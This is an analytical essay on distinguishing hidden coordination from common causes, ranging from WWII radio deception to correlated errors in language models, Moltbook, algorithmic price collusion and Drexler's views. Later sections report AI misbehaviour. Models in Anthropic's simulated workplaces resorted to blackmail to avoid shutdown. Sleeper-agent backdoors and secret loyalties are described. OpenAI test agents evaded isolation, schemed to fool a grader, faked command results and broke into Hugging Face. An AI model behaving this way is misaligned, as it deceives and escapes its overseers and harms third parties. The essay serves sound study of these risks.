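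The Abwehr needed a source independent of its agents. Aerial photographs would have worked, but by 1944 few German aircraft could get over southern England and return. Germany did have one independent check later that summer, when it fired V-1 flying bombs at London and fitted a few of them with radio transmitters. The transmitters showed the bombs landing short, while British-run agents sent misleading reports of where they fell so that the Germans wouldn't correct their aim. R. V. Jones, a British scientific intelligence officer, recounts in *Most Secret War* (1978) that the Germans decided the radio measurements must be wrong because they believed their agents were so reliable.

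The officers who ran the agents had little reason to look harder. An Abwehr officer's standing depended on his spies, and if he reported that the enemy controlled them, he would lose both. The British, meanwhile, were reading the Abwehr's coded messages and could see which stories it believed.

### The Englandspiel

Meanwhile, German officers were doing the same thing to London. The Special Operations Executive (SOE), the British organisation for sabotage in occupied countries, sent the saboteur Thijs Taconis and the radio operator Huub Lauwers to the Netherlands in November 1941 (Englandspiel.eu). The Germans caught Lauwers in March 1942 and made him keep transmitting. SOE announced by radio that another agent was coming, and the Germans were waiting for him when he landed on 27 March. They called the operation the *Englandspiel*, the England game. By April 1943 they controlled 18 radio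 channels to London, according to The Independent.

SOE thought these channels belonged to a growing secret army. But nearly every new agent parachuted to a reception party that London had arranged over a radio the Germans already controlled, so one capture led to the next, and the 18 channels amounted to one source. An agent who landed without a reception party and had orders to avoid the others could have provided a second source.

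SOE had a check against this danger. Each operator was supposed to put agreed mistakes into his messages and leave them out if the enemy had caught him. Lauwers left his out, but SOE carried on. The Independent reports that SOE radioed one operator that he ought to use his security checks, which revealed to the Germans that such checks existed.

Staff in London had an innocent explanation for every missing security check. Messages reached them through bad reception and several stages of coding, and the blog heroespath points out that errors were normal. A tired operator might forget his check, which was a fair reason to ignore one omission. But that explanation became less plausible with each message that lacked the check, because a tired operator would sometimes remember it. Responsibility was also divided, because SOE's traffic at first came through receiving stations that another service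 controlled, as Englandspiel.eu's *Secret services* describes.

Leo Marks, SOE's head of codes, noticed a subtler sign. The Dutch agents never made the coding mistakes that often left other agents' messages unreadable. If, for illustration, an agent under pressure garbles one message in ten, the chance that he sends a hundred in a row without a garble is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. Someone encoding at a desk, with a colleague to check the work, could do it easily.

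Marks describes testing the idea in *Between Silk and Cyanide* (1998). A British operator ended a transmission with "HH", for "Heil Hitler", as German operators habitually did, and the Dutch station at once sent "HH" back. Marks also sent a message he had purposely made too hard for an agent to decipher alone. By his account, the reply showed that somebody had read it. These tests worked because they drew out behaviour that a genuine agent would have been very unlikely to show. However, Marks wrote the book in the early 1980s, about forty years after the events, and it portrays him favourably.

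He couldn't get his superiors to act. Van der Mandele, in an article on the affair, suggests that "tunnel vision" is a better explanation than stupidity, and notes that other SOE sections also ignored signs that the Germans had taken over their radios. He adds that SOE had few successes to show before March 1943. A network in the Netherlands helped justify the organisation and the bombers it borrowed from a reluctant air force.

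Two captured agents, Pieter Dourlein and Ben Ubbink, escaped from prison in August 1943 and made their way to Switzerland. They knew that the Germans were operating captured radios. The Germans used one of these radios to tell London that the two men had gone over to the Gestapo. London trusted the message, although it came over a suspect channel that the two men could expose, and the British locked them up when they reached England.

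The Germans ended the operation on 1 April 1944 with an uncoded message mocking the British for trying to do business in the Netherlands without their "sole agents". That September, guards at the Mauthausen concentration camp killed 47 prisoners from SOE and the resistance, 40 of them Dutch.

People had missed the real coordinator behind the radios, and the failure was so complete that many then wrongly suspected a plan behind it. The publisher's description of Foot's official history, *SOE in the Low Countries*, still lists a traitor in London as a possible explanation, alongside incompetence and poor security. Some Dutch writers thought that Britain had sacrificed the agents to mislead Germany about the invasion site. A Dutch parliamentary inquiry after the war found blunders but no treason.

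### Why the record gives no error rate

These cases can't show whether false merges and false splits are about equally common, because historians choose such cases for their drama. Nobody writes a book about an analyst who correctly judged ten riots to be separate events. False merges become famous when they contribute to a war or a public inquiry, and otherwise remain obscure.

False splits also can't be fully counted, because some coordinators are never detected. Hagen found the same problem in Grimes's sample of exposed plots. If intelligence services had missed 40 hidden coordinators in the last century and one in twenty had later come to light, we would know of two cases. We would also know of two if they had missed only four and half had come to light.

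Whether a case becomes known often depends on who lost a war or whether a government allowed publication. Historians know about the Englandspiel partly because Germany lost and its officers talked. Britain did not let Masterman publish his account of Double-Cross until 1972, so a scholar counting known deceptions in 1960 would probably have left it out. Solar Sunrise is known to have been a false alarm because investigators found the teenagers responsible within weeks. False merges can also go unrefuted, because a conspiracy that never existed has no archive to open. The theory that the Sino-Soviet quarrel was staged survived this way among its believers.

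A usable sample would include every assessment from a fixed period in which a service considered whether several actors had one coordinator, not just the cases that became scandals. Researchers would list the assessments before looking at how the cases turned out. They would need the probabilities analysts gave at the time, since people remember their judgements differently once they know the outcome. They would also need one definition of coordination, because whether the 1981 estimate was right depends on whether the question is about support or direction. Other researchers, who hadn't seen the assessments, would then establish whether there was a coordinator from evidence the analysts didn't have, such as the supposed coordinator's own files.

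Checking past judgments about coordinators against later evidence is laborious but possible. In 2014, David Mandel and Alan Barnes did something similar with 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports and found them well calibrated and, if anything, too cautious. Those forecasts covered many subjects, so they don't show how well analysts detect coordinators. The outcomes of most forecasts also become public, whereas a hidden coordinator may never be discovered.

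The sample would also have to be fairly large. If the true error rate is 10 percent, researchers need about 140 resolved cases to estimate it to within five percentage points with 95 percent confidence. The cases must also be independent. Twenty reports on Iraq and al-Qaeda that all relied on al-Libi would count as little more than one case.

Even then, the researchers would have to report the cases they couldn't resolve. Suppose analysts judged the actors to be independent in 200 cases, and later evidence settles 140 of these and shows that 14 of the 140 judgements were wrong. The error rate is 10 percent among the settled cases, but across all 200 it could be anywhere from 7 percent, if none of the remaining 60 had a hidden coordinator, to 37 percent, if all of them did. Researchers can't assume that the unsettled cases resemble the settled ones, because the best-hidden coordinators would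 be among the unsettled cases.

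## Why separately trained AI systems behave alike without coordinating

Researchers can ask hundreds of AI models the same question while preventing them from exchanging messages. Any similarity in the answers must then come from something other than contact between the models. These experiments show how much similarity to expect without a coordinator. Intelligence analysts seldom know this, and historians can't rerun past events with different people to find out.

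### Copies of one model

The same weights produce the answers of every instance of a model, so a thousand instances aren't a thousand independent actors. Their answers still vary because the program picks each word partly at random. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured how much the errors vary. They gave 15 models 529 questions that call for a rough estimate of a quantity, and collected about 350 answers to each question from every model. No instance saw another's answer.

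Each answer's error was the number of powers of ten between it and the truth. Across the questions, the errors of two instances of the same model had a correlation of 0.906, where 1 means they rise and fall in step and 0 means they are unrelated. For instances of two different models, the correlation was 0.591.

Fortuna and Bertalanič then controlled for the question by subtracting the average error of a model's answers to it in a given run of the experiment. The remaining errors of the model's instances were almost unrelated, with correlations between −0.01 and 0.03. In Reichenbach's terms, the shared average screens off one instance's answer from another's. The instances make similar errors because they are copies of the same model, although they don't communicate.

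A standard formula converts such a correlation, r, into the number of independent answers that N correlated answers are worth:

N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × r)

Answers from thirty instances of one model are equivalent to about 1.1 independent answers (30 ÷ (1 + 29 × 0.906)). Answers from thirty different models would be equivalent to about 1.65. Averaging the answers of thirty instances reduced the error by a median of only 1.7 percent. These models are small by current standards, so the figures may differ for the largest ones.

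It isn't always clear what counts as a separate model. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) point out in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* that a developer can copy an agent, shift its parameters by 1 percent and release it under a new name. Treating the two as independent witnesses would be a mistake, like counting five newspaper stories from a single source as five separate reports.

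### Where the resemblance comes from

AI models from different companies first learn to predict the next word in huge collections of text, which overlap because developers draw on the same public web pages, books and computer code. A mistake common in that text can reappear in every model. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) tested four models on 3,000 yes-or-no questions about the world's writing systems. All four gave the same wrong answer on 172 of them. If the models had erred independently and equally often, each would have had to get almost half the questions wrong to produce that many shared errors. Shared text is a natural explanation, though some questions may have been harder than others.

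Developers also use similar training methods. After the first stage of training, they commonly adjust a model's weights so that it gives more of the answers human raters prefer, and raters at different companies probably have similar preferences. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, cite earlier work in which a model wrote less varied code than the code it was trained on. This loss of variety was greater in models trained on human ratings.

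Some models are built from the same base model, which is a model that has finished the first and most expensive stage of training. Several companies publish their base models, and other developers train them further for their own purposes. Models built from the same base start with the same weights and keep much of what the base model learned, including its errors.

A model trained on another model's answers, a method called distillation, can pick up the other model's phrasing and mistakes along with its skills. If Anthropic is right that three Chinese companies trained their models on Claude's answers, those models may resemble Claude even though nobody at Anthropic directs them. Developers can also distil by accident, because the web now contains a lot of AI-written text.

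Models with different weights can behave alike because they are given similar instructions. A company that deploys a model usually starts each conversation with a standing instruction, called a system prompt, and many companies use it to ask for nearly the same behavior. A researcher who gives several models the same test also creates a common cause of similar behavior, which may be stronger than all the others.

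### Shared mistakes

Two good models will often agree because both are right, so researchers compare their mistakes instead. Kim and colleagues used recorded answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, HuggingFace and Helm. For each pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and counted how often both chose the same wrong answer.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
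|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Models from the same company or with the same base architecture agreed more often than other models. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even after the researchers accounted for shared companies and architectures.

One pair was far more alike than the rest. Google's text-unicorn and palmyra-x-v3, from the company Writer, both failed on about 22 percent of the Helm questions. They gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 percent of those, disagreeing on about four of some 3,100 questions. Two Meta models, one of which appears to be built on the other, agreed on 97 percent. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the Google and Writer models. Agreement of 60 percent is ordinary, but a match this close, like the arsonists' bank account, is very hard to explain without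 a specific connection. The most likely connection is a common origin, perhaps even one model under two names, which doesn't require anyone to direct the answers.

Random guessing is a weak baseline for judging shared errors, because some wrong answers are tempting, even to people. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed on a question picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average, often because that option was attractive. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter baseline. For each pair of models, the researchers use all the other models to estimate how often two wrong answers to the same question match. A pair that matches more often than this probably shares something the others lack, such as an ancestor or a teacher. But this baseline also removes the effect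 of anything all the models share, so it can't show how alike they are as a group.

Separately trained models also make similar forecasting errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of OpenAI's GPT-4o, Claude and Google's Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77. The correlation among human forecasters is typically 0.1 to 0.3, but that range comes from earlier research, so the comparison is rough.

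Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, built a measure of similarity that doesn't rise merely because both models are good. It compares how often two models agree with how often independent models of the same accuracy would:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two models each give the right answer an average probability of 0.8 on questions with four options. If they were independent, they would agree on the right answer with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and on a wrong one with probability 0.2 × 0.2 ÷ 3, or about 0.013, for a total of 0.653. If their observed agreement is 0.80, their similarity is (0.80 − 0.653) ÷ (1 − 0.653), or about 0.42, where 0 means they agree no more than independent models would. Goel and colleagues calculate observed agreement from the probabilities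 each model assigns to all the options, so two models that narrowly prefer different answers still count as fairly similar.

They then had nine models judge answers from 39 models without seeing the correct solutions. The judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this came from accuracy, since good models tend to resemble good judges, but with accuracy held fixed the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. A large model from Alibaba's Qwen family passed 71 percent of the answers from a small Qwen model and 67 percent of those from Meta's larger Llama model, even though the Llama model had scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the questions, with 51 percent correct against 41.

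An AI model that grades another model's answers is likely to mark a mistake as correct if it would have made the same one. To someone who saw only the grades, this could look like collusion, but it requires no agreement between the models. Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, so a company that uses one advanced model to check another may miss the errors they share.

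### Similar answers to open questions

Models also give similar answers when there is no right answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open requests and collected 50 answers per request from each model, using settings that allow a lot of variation. They converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and compared the lists. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, whereas randomly paired answers scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Some wording matched exactly, as when models from DeepSeek and OpenAI both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" in describing a phone case.

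No model in the experiment could influence another, although the name "hivemind" suggests a single mind. Jiang and colleagues mentioned shared data and AI-written training text as possible causes but left the question open.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, re-examined the claim using answers from 43 of the models in Jiang and colleagues' study and new answers from 15 more recent models. They objected to using random pairs of answers as the baseline, because the two answers usually respond to different requests. Any two descriptions of a phone case will be more alike than a description of a phone case and an introduction to a new religion. They instead used pairs of answers that gave different ideas in response to the same request. These pairs had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20 and 32 percent of them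 scored above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues had reported 61 percent above 0.8 for all pairs answering the same request, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. The models' answers were therefore more alike than the shared request alone would explain, but by much less than the original comparison suggested.

In the best-known example, models were asked for a metaphor about time. About 81 percent of the newer models' answers compared time to a river, as did 90 percent of the older models' answers. Nobody has a reliable figure for how often people given the same request make that comparison, but it goes back at least to the Greek philosopher Heraclitus, so the models may be reproducing a human habit.

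The wording of the request mattered too. Schaeffer and colleagues asked for metaphors on twelve topics, then reworded the requests, for instance telling the model it was a poet who avoids clichés. Among answers with a clear central idea, the share using the most common idea fell from 48 percent to about 35 percent. Two companies that use the same plain prompt may therefore get more similar output than they would with different prompts.

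### How a preference passes through lists of numbers

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that distillation can transmit a trait through data that seems to have nothing to do with it. They called this subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

1. Researchers use a system prompt to tell a teacher model that it loves cats.
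2. The teacher continues lists of three-digit numbers.
3. The researchers discard every continuation that contains anything except numbers in the right format.
4. They train a student model on the rest, without showing it the prompt about cats.
5. They ask the student for its favourite animal, and it often answers "cat".

Cloud and colleagues attributed this to the teacher and student starting from the same weights. Training changes the student's weights so that it produces numbers more like the teacher's. Because those weights also affect what the student says about animals, the same change tends to bring its other answers closer to the teacher's as well. A student that starts from different weights can learn the same numbers through a different change, which needn't affect its answers about animals. In their experiments, the trait did not pass between models that started from independent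 weights.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) supports this explanation. A steering vector is a pattern that researchers add to a model's internal activity to push it towards a trait. In the paper, a vector taken from one model improved predictions of that model's own output more reliably than predictions of another model's output.

Nief and colleagues doubted that the effect was robust. They saw it only with LoRA, which trains a small add-on instead of all the weights, and it depended on the prompt. One student named the wolf in about 50 percent of its answers when the system prompt matched the one used in training, but in 13 percent when the researchers left the prompt out. Feng, Springer and colleagues repeated the LoRA tests in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), after tuning the training speed for each size of add-on. With the smallest add-on,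 a student named the cat 87 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent when they trained all the weights on the same data. But training all the weights also transferred the preference when they used far more data, so the effect isn't limited to LoRA.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, used small models with a well-documented training history to test how much a shared starting point matters when a student model learns from a teacher that prefers a particular animal. They counted a transfer when the student was more likely to name that animal than every comparison student, whose teachers had no such preference. When teacher and student had the same base model, the preference transferred in 97 percent of runs, and the typical gain in those runs was 35 percentage points. When the models had different starting weights and had read their training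 text in a different order, it transferred in 19 percent of runs, with a typical gain of less than one point. A shared base model is therefore not necessary for transfer, but in this experiment it made transfer much stronger.

The base model mattered less when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word. With this richer signal, a preference passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. Developers increasingly train models this way, so a trait might spread between model families more easily than the experiments with numbers suggest.

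Two models may share an odd preference that their training data never mentions. They could have exchanged hidden messages, but one may also have been trained on the other's output, or both on output from the same teacher model. Searching the data for suspicious words would not reveal either kind of training, so an investigator needs to know where the data came from.

### Harmful conduct in separate tests

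Models tested separately can also do the same harmful thing. In a 2025 study of what it called agentic misalignment, Anthropic placed 16 models in simulated workplaces, including its own and models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. In the best-known scenario, a model with access to company email learned that an executive planned to shut it down and that he was having an affair. Anthropic reported that models that would normally refuse harmful requests sometimes resorted to blackmail or helped with corporate espionage when this was necessary to pursue their goals (text reprinted in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, 2026).

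The models behaved alike because the experiment gave each of them a similar goal, an obstacle and a harmful way around it. They had probably also learned from many of the same stories about threats and secrets. If 16 employees at different companies had blackmailed their managers in the same month, police would have good reason to look for a connection, but here the experiment was the connection. The results would be just as likely if no model had ever exchanged a message with another, so they are not evidence of a plot. They do suggest that developers working separately had left the same weakness in their models.

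The researchers designed the situations to test for this behaviour, so the study can't show how common it is in ordinary use. Anthropic said at the time that it knew of no case of it in a real deployment.

### Damage without a plot

Kim and colleagues simulated a labour market in which up to 20 firms used AI models to rank the same applicants and each firm interviewed the top quarter. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, each applicant would have a 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3 percent, chance of getting no interview. When each firm picked one of the models at random, about 20 percent of applicants got no interview. Some of them were presumably a poor fit for the job, but an applicant whom the models wrongly undervalued would have been almost as badly off as if the firms had agreed on a blacklist.

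The remedies for a blacklist wouldn't help that applicant. Idowu and colleagues survey the methods authorities use against human cartels and propose versions for AI agents, such as penalties, monitoring and leniency for the first agent to report the others. Leniency works because each conspirator fears that another will confess first. When models merely share a mistake, there is no agreement to report, and cutting the links between them wouldn't correct it. A developer has to fix the cause, for instance by changing the training data or choosing a different base model, and a user can check the answers against an independent source.

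Consulting more models is often a poor substitute. In the study of Colombian law, a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model had the correct answer to 98.4 percent of the questions, but it was often outvoted. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced the error by 6.6 percent compared with teams made up of a single model, but no mixture beat the most accurate model. They also let instances of a model see one another's answers and revise their own. After three rounds, the spread of their answers had shrunk by 93 percent, while their shared error was almost unchanged. A user who saw only the final answers would have found them much more convincing, although their closer agreement was little reason to trust them more.

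Shared failures are easier to deal with in one respect, because models that aren't in contact can't adapt as a group. If a developer trains one model not to blackmail anyone, the other 15 don't respond by changing tactics or taking over its task, as a coordinator could order them to do. The models may still change together if their developers train new versions on the same published accounts of the tests. From outside, this could look like a group learning to avoid detection.

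## How AI agents have coordinated, and who was behind them

In those experiments, researchers kept the models apart. But agents that share a website, a computer network or a market can affect one another, and one person may be steering several of them. An observer who sees them act together has to ask whether a hidden human directed them, whether they exchanged messages, or whether they adjusted to one another without communicating.

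### The people behind Moltbook

Moltbook, a discussion site meant only for AI agents, opened in late January 2026. Within days, its agents seemed to have founded a religion, published manifestos against humanity and begun to invent a secret language. Many people took this as evidence that the agents were organising themselves into a society.

Moltbook had left its database open, and the security company Wiz found in it about 17,000 human owners behind some 1.5 million agents. Wiz's Gal Nagli could pose as any agent, and Fortune (2026) reports his view that nobody could verify whether an agent or a person had written a given post. But owners don't necessarily choose what their agents write. According to *When Agents Talk* (2026), owners write the files that set an agent's character and interests, and some probably leave it a lot of freedom. The study also found that people got round the site's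 check for human users to run spam campaigns and plant instructions for other people's agents to follow.

Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to tell steered agents from unsteered ones by their timing. Moltbook's agents ran on a program that wakes each one every four hours or more to read the site and perhaps post. A person can prompt an agent at any moment, which makes the gaps between its posts uneven. Li measured this with the coefficient of variation:

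variation = standard deviation of the gaps ÷ average gap

An agent whose posts are 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours apart has a variation of 0.18. One whose posts are 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours apart has the same average gap but a variation of 1.3. Li classified agents below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3 percent were classified as autonomous and 54.8 percent as human-influenced.

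These percentages are rough, because an unreliable server can make an unsteered agent post irregularly and a spammer's script can post at regular intervals. Li didn't know how any of the accounts were actually operated, so the main check was an outage after which every owner had to reconnect their agents. Li reports that irregular accounts came back first, making up 87.7 percent of those that posted in the first six hours, and treats this as support for the method. But elsewhere Li also treats the opposite order as support, saying that regular accounts resumed before people did.

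Li also looked for the origin of six themes that had made headlines. None began with an account that posted regularly, and three began with accounts whose posting was clearly irregular. The agents' habit of writing about "my human" came from Moltbook, which gave every agent a file suggesting that it share something it had helped its human with. This common cause explains why thousands of agents with different owners used the same phrase. Euronews (2026) quotes the man who wrote a popular manifesto about the end of the "age of humans" as saying that he had pretended to be a language model because he thought it would be funny.

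The best evidence of a single coordinator comes from four accounts that wrote about a third of the comments Li collected. When two or more of them commented on the same post, the typical gap was 12 seconds, and almost all their comments date from one day, 5 February. Li concluded that one person ran all four. Unconnected scripts watching the same list of new posts would also reply close together, so the short gap is weaker evidence than it looks. The burst of activity from all four on the same day is harder to explain that way. But their comments were more varied than those of ordinary accounts, which Li concedes counts against a single operator. Login or payment records might settle the question, but Li had only public data.

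Moltbook had 1.5 million accounts and about 17,000 owners, an average of 88 accounts each. It was a mistake to see the site as one machine society, because the accounts belonged to many different owners. It would also be a mistake to count every account as a separate actor, because many shared an owner.

### Loyalties built in by a developer

A model's developer could hide more deeply than Moltbook's owners did. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe "secret loyalties", where an AI system appears to serve its users or its government but advances one person's interests when it gets the chance. Their scenario runs roughly like this:

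1. Someone with enough access at an AI company trains a secret loyalty into a model that does AI research.
2. That model helps to build later models and passes the loyalty on to them.
3. Companies, ministries and armed forces adopt those models for separate purposes.
4. The models act together when the person they serve can use them to seize power.

The coordinator of such a plot might never have to message the systems, because training would already have made them loyal. An investigator who looked for communication between them might find none. Few people would need to know about the plot, so the argument that somebody would have talked is weak.

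Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warn of this danger but don't claim that anyone has done it. Experiments support parts of the scenario. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour, so a developer can plant behaviour that stays hidden until a trigger appears. In the subliminal learning experiments, models also passed on preferences unnoticed. But a preference for cats or a response to a date is much simpler than a loyalty that must guide a model in unfamiliar situations, and neither set of experiments tested whether a model would deliberately pass on such a loyalty.

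### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI tested its agents' hacking skills on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a secret code. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to isolate each one, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate. Between 8 and 13 July they sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of these agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

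The fullest account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Two of the three work for METR and one for Redwood Research, both independent research organisations, and they spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI published its own technical report in August, on the same day as their paper.

Agents were leaving each other messages before the attack. On 12 May an agent in training needed a file it couldn't reach, so it left a note for other agents in a store of software packages they all used. Other agents found such notes the next day and added their own. In early July OpenAI replaced the store, which erased the notes, but on 8 July agents found another way to leave text in the new one. OpenAI says its main model in the incident had been in training while the earlier message board existed. The model may have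 learned to look for one, which would help to explain why so many agents did so.

Many of the agents had impossible tasks. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the target programs can't be broken through the specified flaw. On the evening of 8 July, an agent calling itself PHASEONE10841 concluded that its task was impossible and posted a request for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had written 1,188 messages.

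The agents soon worked out how to compute the flags without breaking into anything. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and inferred that a grader would check their transcripts and reject flags obtained that way. Wijk and colleagues believe this inference was wrong, and that the agents could have passed by just submitting the flags. Instead they started several projects to fool the supposed grader, and some looked to Hugging Face for clues about how it worked.

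On 10 July one agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the internet and posted them to the board. Early the next morning it found a way to read data from the company's servers. After a second agent confirmed this, the share of the board's agents taking part in the attack rose from about 20 percent to more than 90 percent. By 12 July the agents had administrator-level access to parts of Hugging Face's systems.

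### Whether the agents had a leader

Ten hours after the first message, a new agent took over PHASEONE10841's notes. It had the same task and a much larger computing budget. This successor sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, about 10 percent of all assignments on the board while it was active. Wijk and colleagues traced the work of 30 randomly chosen agents and found that 9 had received a task that originated with the successor. With such a small sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 17 to 48 percent.

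The successor was therefore an important organiser, but most assignments came from others. The main organisers of the attack on Hugging Face were other agents, including the one that first ran its own commands on the company's servers. They divided the attack into "lanes" and assigned agents to them.

Most agents joined because they already wanted to fool the grader and saw that somebody had found a promising way to do it, not because of an order. An AI classifier listed every reason that appeared in the written reasoning of the 100 agents that joined around the busiest hour. It found an interest in the grader in 97 of them, an assignment or division of labour in 25, and a wish to help other agents in 21. The investigators didn't have time to check these classifications carefully.

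The agents' rules also let any of them post HOLD or VETO to stop another. One agent considered emailing the owner of a private dataset, asked the board for consent and dropped the idea when another agent vetoed it. In other cases agents ignored a hold, and one went ahead with a risky step after allowing about 40 seconds for objections. No agent seems to have been able to stop all the others.

At about 01:30 on 12 July a large fraction of the agents stopped running at once, including the most important coordinators, probably because some outside process had ended them. The attack then shrank, but this doesn't show that the remaining agents needed coordinators, because many ordinary agents had stopped too and the attack had produced little that helped to fool the grader. By 13 July the remaining agents had turned back to OpenAI's package store and gained administrator access to it.

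This evidence fits agents who shared a goal and a board better than agents under a single command. Several agents directed particular acts, but none controlled the whole campaign.

Agents acting as "recruiters" looked for others with little budget left and persuaded them to run experiments that would probably ruin those agents' own tasks. One agent hesitated, but ran the experiment after another argued that its score was already spoiled and the result would help hundreds. About 95 percent of the agents ran the same internal model, which OpenAI had trained for persistence and for working with other agents. Hundreds of them joining was therefore much less informative than hundreds of independent decisions would have been.

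### Whether a human was behind it

Neither report describes a person who told the agents to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI set the tasks, supplied the computers, and instructed the agents to use only the specified flaw. It could also end the tests, and did so after it connected its agents with the attack on 20 July. Like the United States with the contras, OpenAI had the potential to control the agents, but that doesn't show that it directed them.

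OpenAI could also have restrained them earlier. On 27 June its security staff traced suspicious network activity to agents using the package store as a message board, and the staff on call advised that the test didn't have to stop. OpenAI says its incident response leaders did not understand the board's significance at the time.

The investigators had far better records than intelligence services usually get. They had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning, and they could trace 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that produced them. They could also distinguish imitation from independent invention. Two agents set up personal mailboxes on the board five hours apart, apparently without contact, while a later agent looked at an existing mailbox and wrote that it would copy the idea. PHASEONE10841 wrongly wrote that many agents had discovered messaging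 simultaneously, when its own request had inspired most of them.

The records have weaknesses too. Anyone on the board could post under any name, and agents began to sign messages cryptographically only on 13 July, after one had accidentally impersonated another. Agents had faked command results in about 7 percent of the transcripts, although the fakes the investigators found were all small tests. The investigators had so much text that they had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, and they couldn't rule out that it misled them. They also had little time to look for team structures, the search most relevant to leadership.

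Agents can cooperate without being active at the same time. On 19 July, agents running a different internal OpenAI model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the package store, and used them to regain administrator access. Ending every agent from the first attack would not have prevented this, because OpenAI also had to find and remove what they had left behind.

### Prices that rise without messages

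Antitrust law generally allows sellers to keep prices high without an agreement, and economists have tested whether software does this too. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Emilio Calvano and colleagues let simple learning programs set prices in a simulated market. Each program could see recent prices and its own profits, but it could not send messages and had no instruction to cooperate. The economists measured the outcome like this:

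profit gain = (actual profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

If sellers would earn 100 under competition and 150 by acting as one monopolist, a profit of 140 is 0.8 of the possible gain. Two programs typically reached between 0.7 and 0.9. In the main version of the experiment, the share was about 0.85 with two sellers, 0.64 with three and 0.56 with four.

High prices alone could mean that the programs had failed to learn to compete, so Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price for a single round. Its rival cut its price in response, and both returned to the high price over the next few rounds. This is tacit coordination, because whether each program keeps its price high depends on how the other will react. Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin replied in 2023 that such outcomes can come from poor exploration, when programs settle on a strategy before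 learning that undercutting is profitable. The programs also needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn, which made it doubtful that they would behave this way in a real market.

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had agents based on GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, set prices. The agents saw past prices and their own notes, and were told to maximise long-run profit. Within just 300 rounds, they charged more than competitive prices. Small changes in the instructions affected these prices. Agents told to avoid undermining profitability charged more than agents reminded that a lower price usually sells more. In their notes, the agents often expressed concern about starting a price war. Competing agents ran the same model, which may explain why they began with similar prices. But their concern about a rival's reaction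 is closer to tacit coordination.

Newer experiments cover other forms of collusion. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), Ryan Lin and colleagues let agents sell more than one product, and the agents often divided the market by each concentrating on a different product. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), Kushal Agrawal and colleagues let some sellers talk to one another. Those sellers colluded more, and how much depended on the model and on pressure from a simulated superior.

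Some evidence also comes from real markets. Stephanie Assad and colleagues studied German petrol stations after pricing software became widely available in 2017. Where two stations competed, profit margins rose only if both seemed to have adopted the software. Margins did not rise at stations without a nearby competitor. The economists inferred which stations used the software from sudden changes in how they set prices. They couldn't tell whether two competitors had bought it from the same supplier, which would be a coordinator if it set prices for both.

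### Would advanced systems collude?

Eric Drexler's *Applying Superintelligence Without Collusion* (2022) disputes some AI researchers' expectation that advanced systems used to check one another would join forces against their users. He argued that collusion becomes harder when there are many systems with different abilities and aims, when they have few ways to communicate and little memory of earlier dealings, and when any of them can gain by exposing the others. Developers can choose these conditions, so in his view they can use powerful systems without having to trust each one.

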